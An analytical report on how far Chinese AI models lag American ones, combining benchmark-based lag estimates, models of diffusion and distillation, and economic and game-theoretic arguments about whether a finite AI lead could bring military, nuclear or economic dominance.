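For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag American ones by finding how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. On Epoch's capabilities index, the lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

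Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore also roughly compare Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI's comparison is lenient toward open models because it counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better.

Two governments run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

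In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of coding web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until then, American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 then placed K3 on two indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from the company Artificial Analysis, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

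| What the estimate compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models, Epoch index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, Epoch index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, US government tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
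| Open and closed models, British hacking tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, British hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because definitions differ. If an open model must score higher than a closed one to count as having caught up, Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six. Most of the evidence still suggests that the lag is shorter than it was in early 2024. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

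There is less evidence on time horizons. METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 performed about as well as the best models of late 2024, a lag of around half a year. In *louismegatron's Shortform*, a forum user found no Chinese models in METR's newer dataset, but calculated from the older data that Chinese models could match American ones by attempting each task twice. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 51% of the time. But a second attempt helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and if the failures are due to chance rather than a missing skill.

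### What biases the estimates

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and they can train their models to do well on famous ones. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI's evaluation, which included tests that were not public, found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished software engineering test, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

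The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem. According to scaling01, 58% of its weight comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers do well on. Kimi K3 looked much weaker in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in web browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

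News reports often give the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores, which makes it look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier. These percentages come from different tests and don't convert into months.

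A small gap in scores can also hide a large difference in reliability. On the science questions, V4 Pro scored only six points below GPT-5.5 but made 2.5 times as many errors. Over several years, the choice of test alone can create a trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once leader and follower both score nearly 100% on an old test, the gap seems to have closed.

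Unreleased models bias the estimates in the same direction. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, but the public didn't get a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, until June. Dating that level of ability by the public release underestimates Anthropic's lead by three and a half months. Followers may hold models back too, but Chinese developers usually have less reason to, and scaling01 thinks they do less safety testing before release. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mostly because American companies were withholding their best models.

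### Whether automated research has widened the gap

The gap between the best released American and Chinese models has not grown since late 2025, when progress at Anthropic sped up. It should have grown if automating research helps the leader most. In Epoch AI's data, the best American model was 7.7 points ahead of the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 and 7.8 points ahead in May 2026. In July, Fable 5 was about 4.5 points ahead of scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. Under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, these leads correspond to 3.3 times as much effective compute at the first two dates and twice as much in July.

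Whether Anthropic's lead is growing rapidly or is nearly stable depends on whether one internal model, Mythos Preview, is counted. scaling01 fitted trend lines to each developer's scores and found that Anthropic gained 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18 without it. Z.ai, the fastest Chinese developer, gained 16. Anthropic's advantage over Z.ai in effective compute would grow almost fourfold each year with Mythos Preview included, but only by about a third without it.

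The lag is also slow to reflect an acceleration by the leader, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored twice as far above Kimi K3. Capturing the leader's newest progress requires estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's trend lines project that, if the trends continue, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with an interval of about 9 to 14 months.

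Followers can also automate their research, and they can copy what the leader learns from its automated research. So a stable gap doesn't show that automation is failing to help the leader.

### Gan's model of diffusion

Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to followers, lets a follower avoid some of the bottlenecks that slow the leader. A follower that learns which method worked can skip the leader's failed experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, so a follower that knew exactly what to do could in principle avoid much of the rest.

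Gan models this by splitting the follower's progress into two parts:

follower's speed = a + δ · G

Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, G shrinks and diffusion weakens, until the follower has little left but its own research. It therefore needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests. With a constant a, the catch-up time is

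T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research (δG/a) at the moment the leader halts.

If research speeds were constant, the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in Gan's scenario would be compatible only if diffusion supplied about 80% of the follower's progress (u ≈ 3.9). In the full calibration, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

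Nobody has measured any of these values. The six-month and 12-month figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is calculated from them. With the same catch-up time, the constant-speed formula would give 94% for a follower four months behind and 58% for one eight months behind.

The 81% figure may be too high. In the calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally capable AI. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States, should reach 38% of the leader's pace. For the follower's pace to be only 13%, the leader would need 58 times as much compute. Unless Chinese developers have other serious handicaps, they probably do more of their own research than the scenario implies.

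If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Diffusion can therefore keep the gap finite even if nothing caps research effort. Without diffusion, the long-run ratio depends on compute and the returns to research. The table applies the constant-speed formula to a follower that starts six months behind, assuming that the leader's effective compute originally grows 12-fold a year and that G is measured on a logarithmic scale. These calculations are illustrative and do not come from Gan.

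| Leader's pace | Ratio after a year if diffusion continues | Ratio after a year if diffusion stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.5 (the starting ratio) | 25 |
| Doubled | 12 | 300 |

Stopping diffusion widens the gap more than doubling the leader's pace does, because this follower does little research of its own. If diffusion continues and the leader stays at double speed, the ratio of leader to follower eventually settles at about 17, but the lag rises only from 6 months to 6.8. A leader could therefore be pulling far ahead in capability even if published estimates of the lag stay stable.

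The formula also leaves out the resources needed for copying. A follower needs chips to train a model with the leader's methods, and people who can make those methods work. A leader can also lower δ by publishing less or releasing its models later, which it might do if it wanted to dominate the economy.

### Distillation

The most disputed form of diffusion is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale in an advisory of September 8, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

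Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

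Public data can't establish whether distillation is helping Chinese developers catch up. scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for a sudden acceleration in scores, and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but training for popular benchmarks, or the general advantage of following someone who has already shown what works, would explain it equally well. scaling01 also looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which exaggerates the trend.

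Kimi K3's abilities are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests to attack software, so a competitor can collect many examples of their web design but few working exploits. However, the model would show the same pattern if its developer had prioritized popular coding benchmarks over hacking.

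The United States is now trying to restrict distillation as well as chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, diffusion would have to weaken by a third to raise the lag from six months to nine. Cutting off the follower's own research without changing diffusion would raise the lag only to 7.5 months. Real chip controls would probably have a larger effect than that, since distillation also takes compute.

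### Diminishing returns to training compute

Followers might also catch up because extra compute helps the leader less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that increases its spending on training about 3.6-fold each year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next word of a text:

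loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Every tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, and no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7.

The two developers start with equal budgets, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The leader pulls ahead at first, but under the formula the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, although the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the follower. By then the leader is so close to the lowest loss the formula allows that its extra compute hardly helps, while shared progress in chips and algorithms keeps improving the follower's model.

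Gundlach and colleagues expect even faster convergence for people who only want to run models. They estimate that the price of running a given model falls at least ninefold a year, so someone with a fixed budget can soon afford one close to the best. Their data partly support this. On a test of general knowledge, the gap between cheap models and the best ones has narrowed sharply, but the gap looks constant or growing when they compare models of a fixed size.

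The argument depends on every developer getting all new algorithms immediately. If the meek developer got only the better chips, then by the same formula the gap in loss would peak at 0.55 after nearly six years and still be 0.49 after ten. Diminishing returns eventually close the gap, but secret algorithms could delay this for decades.

### Whether text prediction measures useful capability

Capabilities may not converge even if losses do. Gundlach and colleagues assume that most abilities improve as loss falls, and they translate loss into scores on a multiple-choice test. The gap in scores grows and then closes, as it does for loss. But they find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

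Small differences in loss can also matter more than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. For a loss difference of 0.09, their formula gives about 30 tokens, or a couple of sentences. An agent working on a long project may produce millions of tokens, so even this difference could matter.

Another problem is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which can give it abilities that the text didn't contain. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, a few months after the acceleration in Epoch's own index. Both happened around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues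 say they are unsure whether their argument still holds when models learn this way or from data the models generate themselves.

Competition is another exception. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, notes that in adversarial games a player with exponentially growing compute may keep pulling away from its opponents, at least until play is close to perfect. A cyberattack or a war is more like such a game than like a knowledge test, because success depends on being better than the opponent.

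Epoch AI's index, which has no fixed maximum, suggests that the gap widens. If its score keeps rising by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, a leader that increases its spending 3.6-fold a year gains more than 8 points a year on a developer with a fixed budget, even if they share every algorithm. In the same scenario, the difference in loss shrinks after the fourth year. Nobody knows how long the index's relationship with compute will last, because it depends on benchmark developers continuing to write harder tests. But the index fits recent experience with agents better than loss does, since a 7.7-point gap came with large differences on hard tasks.

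### When algorithms make the difference

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in his December 2026 essay that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

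Outside data also show that large training runs don't guarantee a lead. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, the American company xAI used 7.6 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later, yet Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. Alibaba's best open model of July 2025 scored only 1.6 points below Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute. (If Alibaba's developers learned from the output of stronger models, that figure leaves out the compute used to train those models.)

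If good algorithms matter more than very large training runs, Chinese developers might come close to American models with much less compute. That possibility weakens a common argument, made by gleech on a personal website, that Chinese developers have too little compute to have really matched American models. A budget of 10^26 operations is about 17 times what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. That is a big step, but far smaller than the differences in Gundlach and colleagues' scenario.

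Kaplan's statement agrees with *Meek Models* that training compute alone does not keep a leader ahead, but it undermines the paper's expectation that followers will therefore converge with the leader. *Meek Models* assumes that every developer has the same algorithms, while Kaplan describes a company whose models improved mainly because its algorithms did. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a leader with more chips can keep finding new methods while its competitors copy the old ones. Its lead then depends on how quickly it makes discoveries and how long it can keep them secret.

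## When a finite capability ratio gives military or political dominance

A leader that finds new methods faster than its rivals can copy them might stay several times as capable as they are for years. That may not give it a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology is sufficient depends on what everyone else has, so one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be too weak today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every attack its rivals could make, now or later.

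Whether a given capability ratio is decisive depends on how strongly it affects the outcome of a conflict and on whether the weaker side can still do unacceptable harm.

### How the chance of winning depends on the ratio

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which convert each side's resources into its chance of winning. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If two sides commit resources x and y, the first wins with probability

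x^d / (x^d + y^d)

The exponent d measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. When d is small, the weaker side often wins anyway.

| Ratio of resources | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 12 | 78% | 92% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

World domination also requires beating everyone who could resist. If a leader had to win separate contests against the eight other nuclear-armed states, a 75% chance in each would give it only a 10% chance of winning all eight. With a capability ratio of 3 and d = 4, it would have a 91% chance of winning all eight.

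Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the formula can also give each side's share of the prize. A leader that always gets three quarters of what it wants is powerful, but it doesn't rule the world. Hirshleifer also proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y−x)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of resources matters. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. With k = 0.04, a value from one of his examples, a side with 30 units beats a side with 10 about 69% of the time. If both grow tenfold, to 300 and 100, the stronger side wins 99.97% of the time, even though the ratio is still 3. So a finite ratio could become decisive simply because both sides keep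 growing.

The weaker side may also give up without a fight. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize four times as much as the other. The side that values it more commits 66 units, while its opponent commits nothing and still keeps 7% of the prize. A leader could gain political dominance this way if its rivals cared less about the outcome, but a government defending its own survival usually cares a great deal.

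Weaker sides also often put a larger share of their resources into conflict. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have reason to do this, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. For instance, a leader with three times its follower's resources has no military advantage if it spends 5% of them on the contest and the follower spends 15% of its own. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough.

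### Many copies of a slightly worse AI

A follower might try to make up for worse AI with larger numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described the trade-off between numbers and quality during the First World War. Suppose two armies of x and y soldiers shoot at each other, and each soldier disables u or v opponents per hour, respectively:

dx/dt = −v · y  
dy/dt = −u · x

The quantity u·x² − v·y² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. This is Lanchester's square law. An army with twice as many soldiers as its opponent, each half as effective, wins with 71% of its soldiers left. To beat an army three times as large, a side needs soldiers more than nine times as effective.

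A follower usually can't make up for a slightly worse AI by running more copies of it, because copies need chips and the leader has more. With four times the compute and three times the efficiency, the leader could run 12 times as many copies of an equally good model. The square law helps the follower only if it has more of something physical. If its factories build three times as many drones, the leader's drones have to be nine times as effective to match them, and better software might not achieve that.

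The law also applies only when fighters can concentrate their fire on visible targets, as Hwang (2009) explains in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*. When the targets are hidden, as in guerrilla warfare, a linear law applies, and doubling an army's numbers is worth only as much as doubling its quality. In AI research, numbers are worth even less because of the penalty for working in parallel.

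In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats them as the case in which d is infinite. Hwang thinks this may be misleading, because the equations approximate a random process and work best for large armies that are not evenly matched. Real battles also depend on skill. Hwang describes research by the military analyst Stephen Biddle, who argues that tactics and doctrine can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. Nobody knows what d would be in a war between countries with advanced AI.

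### Advantages that depend on being first

Other advantages come from crossing a threshold. A system that finds most of a rival's nuclear submarines may be of little use in a first strike, while one that finds all of them could be decisive.

Suppose a capability of this kind requires an AI at level 100. If the leader is at 110 and the follower at 95, only the leader has the capability, although the ratio is only about 1.2. Later, when the leader is at 1,100 and the follower at 200, both have it, although the ratio has grown to 5.5. The leader's advantage lasts until the follower crosses the threshold or finds a countermeasure, so the time lag matters more than the ratio. Similarly, a secret flaw in a rival's computer network is useful only until the rival repairs it.

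Being first doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said this was because American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war or look like aggressors.

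### Nuclear retaliation against a stronger rival

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that a country can resist a far stronger rival as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they can't force it to give up anything it values enough. Tullock's formula would give the stronger side a 99.9% chance of winning at a ratio of 1,000, even with d = 1, but it fails here because the weaker side can make victory unbearable for the stronger one.

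An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's weapons first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when such an attack would pay. If it succeeds with probability π, it is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

[cost of attacking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation] / π

The table applies this to a rival with 100 launchers. It ignores the cost of attacking and assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and that one surviving launcher can inflict the full damage.

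| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Gain needed, relative to the damage from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 times |
| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 99.9% | 90% | About a tenth |
| 99.99% | 99% | About a hundredth |

Steadily improving tracking and targeting is therefore much like crossing a threshold. An attack that looks absurd with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher could tempt a risk-taking leader at 99.9%. But the formula doesn't account for risk aversion, and few leaders would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing their major cities, whatever the expected gain.

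*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a race to human-level AI more dangerous than a nuclear standoff because the paper assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. This assumes the answer to the question of whether a finite lead in capability gives dominance. A country that loses an AI race still has its nuclear-armed submarines, and the leader has to find a way to stop them from retaliating.

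Strategists also disagree about whether a partly successful first strike would be useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Official American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, even the ability to carry out an imperfect first strike makes threats more credible, so a finite AI lead would give a country more leverage.

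### What AI could do to nuclear forces

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. But an attacker would need to locate every submarine at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also jam sensors or play recorded submarine noise from decoys. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

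China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. These look more vulnerable, because AI could quickly search the satellite images and intercepted signals that countries already collect but have too few analysts to examine. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so the ratio of AI capability is a poor guide to whether the trucks survive.

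Missile defense may have to hit hundreds of warheads, traveling at 20 times the speed of sound, within 30 minutes. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, and rivals have strong reason to hide that data. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defense would not stop Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country.

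AI could also help an attacker disable the networks leaders use to command their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way to do this. Such an attack could delay a response while the attacker destroyed the weapons. But these networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and an intruder who stays in them long enough to prepare an attack risks discovery. Cutting off a country's leaders also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a counterattack if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

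### Whether cheaper engineering could reverse the odds

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power is possible but expensive. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the leader's engineering, interceptors might cost $100,000, and the leader could build more of them than its rival could build missiles. The leader could also afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

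This example requires a hundredfold cut in interceptor costs, so a tenfold cut would not be enough. Interceptors would still cost $1 million each, as much as the missiles. The follower would also use AI to make its missiles cheaper. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the follower's fivefold, a $1 million interceptor would face a $200,000 missile. To overcome a ten-to-one cost disadvantage, the leader needs to cut its costs by a factor more than ten times as large as the follower's.

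Even the tenfold cut may be optimistic. At the two space companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. Any further cut would have to come from production, where companies pay for welders and materials as well as engineers. Some production costs could still fall a lot, because engineering and testing add to the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars.

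Pimpale's most worrying point may be that more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and less fallout, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the restraints Winter-Levy relies on, leaders' reluctance to commit mass murder.

### What a lead of a few months could be worth

Kokotajlo no longer claims that a project could easily keep a long lead in calendar time, but still thinks a short lead could be decisive. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo estimated that if AI makes progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to 50 years of military technology, more than the 20 to 40 years that were arguably enough for a small country to beat a large one in the past century.

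Such a lead could also mean an advantage of many orders of magnitude in effective compute. The 2024 forecast *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, suggested that automated research could multiply effective compute at least 100,000-fold in a year. At a steady pace, that would be a factor of 316 in six months. Davidson estimated a factor of about a million for a very fast software explosion.

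Nobody knows how much military strength a given advantage in effective compute provides. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that a tenfold advantage doubles military strength and that d is 2.

| Growth in effective compute | Ratio at a six-month lag | Ratio of military strength | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year | 3.5 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 100,000-fold a year | 316 | 5.7 | 97% |
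| A millionfold in six months | 1,000,000 | 64 | 99.98% |

If progress becomes that fast, Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strong, even if AI capability translates poorly into military strength. At today's pace, the same six-month lead would leave the outcome of a war uncertain.

One weakness of the historical comparison is that armies that were decades ahead had already built their weapons, whereas a leader that gained 50 years of designs in six months would still have mostly its old arsenal, because factories and tests take time. Kokotajlo replies that superintelligent AI might avoid this delay, for example by designing tiny self-replicating machines and getting existing laboratories to build them in under three months. Kokotajlo considers this between 5% and 50% likely.

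Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even if the technology changed overnight, they would still have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and reorganize their bureaucracies. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the problems in finding hidden weapons may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure. Military superiority also doesn't always bring political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars.

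Winter-Levy argues that dominance depends critically on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a usable advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. The leader probably could do this for a while in the software explosion that Kokotajlo describes, and both Winter-Levy and Lalwani think governments should take that possibility seriously.

### Whether a leader would know in time

A leader also has to recognize that its advantage is decisive, which is hard because it can't rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear arsenal. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts the president would believe it, let alone risk the country on it.

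Statistics support this doubt. An attacker would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that a system fails against fewer than one launcher in 1,000. It could run these trials against its own submarines and trucks, but the trials wouldn't include any decoys the rival had kept secret. Software for attacking a command network is just as hard to test, because trying it on the real network might look like the start of a war.

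Testing also uses up the lead. If a leader is six months ahead and needs four months to check its new capability and prepare its forces, it has two months left to use that capability. If it needs eight months, the follower may have caught up by then. Faster AI progress makes this problem worse unless the checks get faster too.

A leader could secretly gain a large advantage by using AI to analyze intelligence it already collected, whereas rivals would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors. But it couldn't coerce rivals with a capability they didn't know about. If it proved to a rival that it knew where the rival's submarines were, the rival would try to find out how and hide them better. A surprise attack would avoid this problem, but the leader would need to be nearly certain of success, which is hard to achieve.

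Rivals may react before the leader has any decisive advantage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the mere impression that an adversary could find a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in their deterrents. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate could also let computers decide when to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

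A follower could instead sabotage the leader's training runs or bomb its data centers. Pimpale warns that the most extreme of these actions would probably start a war, and that such attacks work only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. The follower would therefore have to decide whether to attack while it was still unclear, perhaps even to the leader, whether the lead would ever be decisive.

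## Whether a leader could dominate through economic growth

A leader that can't safely attack a nuclear-armed rival might still outgrow it. A country that produced nearly everything in the world could outspend its rivals on anything. Reaching that position would depend on whether a lead in AI makes a country richer in ways that enlarge the lead.

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from everyone else. The studies it reviews project that AI will raise GDP by between 1% and 45% if people remain necessary for some work. Even if the rest of the world gained nothing, a 45% gain would raise the American share of world output only from about 25% to 33%. But the council also cites an estimate that growth would reach 45% a year if AI could do every human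 task. If the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, the United States would then produce more than half of world output in just over three years. The case for economic dominance therefore depends on nearly complete automation.

### Sytsma's model of two blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND research report, models this kind of race. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance. This depends on whether the gap is growing, so even a small gap can qualify.

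The model has a leader and a follower bloc, and AI can replace human labor perfectly in both. It tracks three gaps: technology (Q), which is how productive each unit of labor is, deployment (D), which is how much AI labor the economy uses, and the hardware to run it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows (the symbols differ from Sytsma's):

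dQ/dt = −f_Q · Q + c_L · (smaller of D and H)  
dD/dt = −f_D · D + c_A · Q − c_B · (D − H)  
dH/dt = −f_H · H + c_R · Y

The three f's are the rates at which the gaps would close on their own, as the follower imitates the leader and builds its own capacity. The c's link the gaps together:

- c_L is learning, the improvement in technology that comes from using AI widely.
- c_A is adoption, the extra deployment that better technology makes worthwhile.
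- c_B is the hardware bottleneck, which holds deployment back only when D exceeds H.
- c_R is reinvestment, the extra hardware that a richer bloc buys.

The income gap, Y, equals Q plus the smaller of D and H if investment in ordinary capital such as factories responds quickly. If it responds slowly, Y takes longer to reach that level.

### Three ways for the gaps to grow

Sytsma's Appendix A derives the conditions under which the gaps grow instead of closing. In the notation above, any one of these is enough:

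- **Self-improving technology:** f_Q is negative
- **Deployment and learning, with plentiful hardware:** c_L · c_A > f_Q · f_D
- **Reinvested income, with scarce hardware:** c_R · (c_L + f_Q) > f_Q · f_H

In the first case, better AI speeds up the leader's research so much that the technology gap widens by itself. No other term in the equations narrows the gap, so any negative f_Q, however close to zero, leads to divergence. In the second, wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, which leads to wider use. To cause divergence, this loop has to be stronger than the imitation and market saturation that close the two gaps.

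The third case, in which hardware is scarce, matters most for the bottleneck argument. Better technology alone doesn't let the leader deploy more AI, but it does raise the leader's income. The leader can spend that extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment and more learning. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the growth of the income gap but leaves all three thresholds unchanged.

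### How scarce hardware can protect the leader

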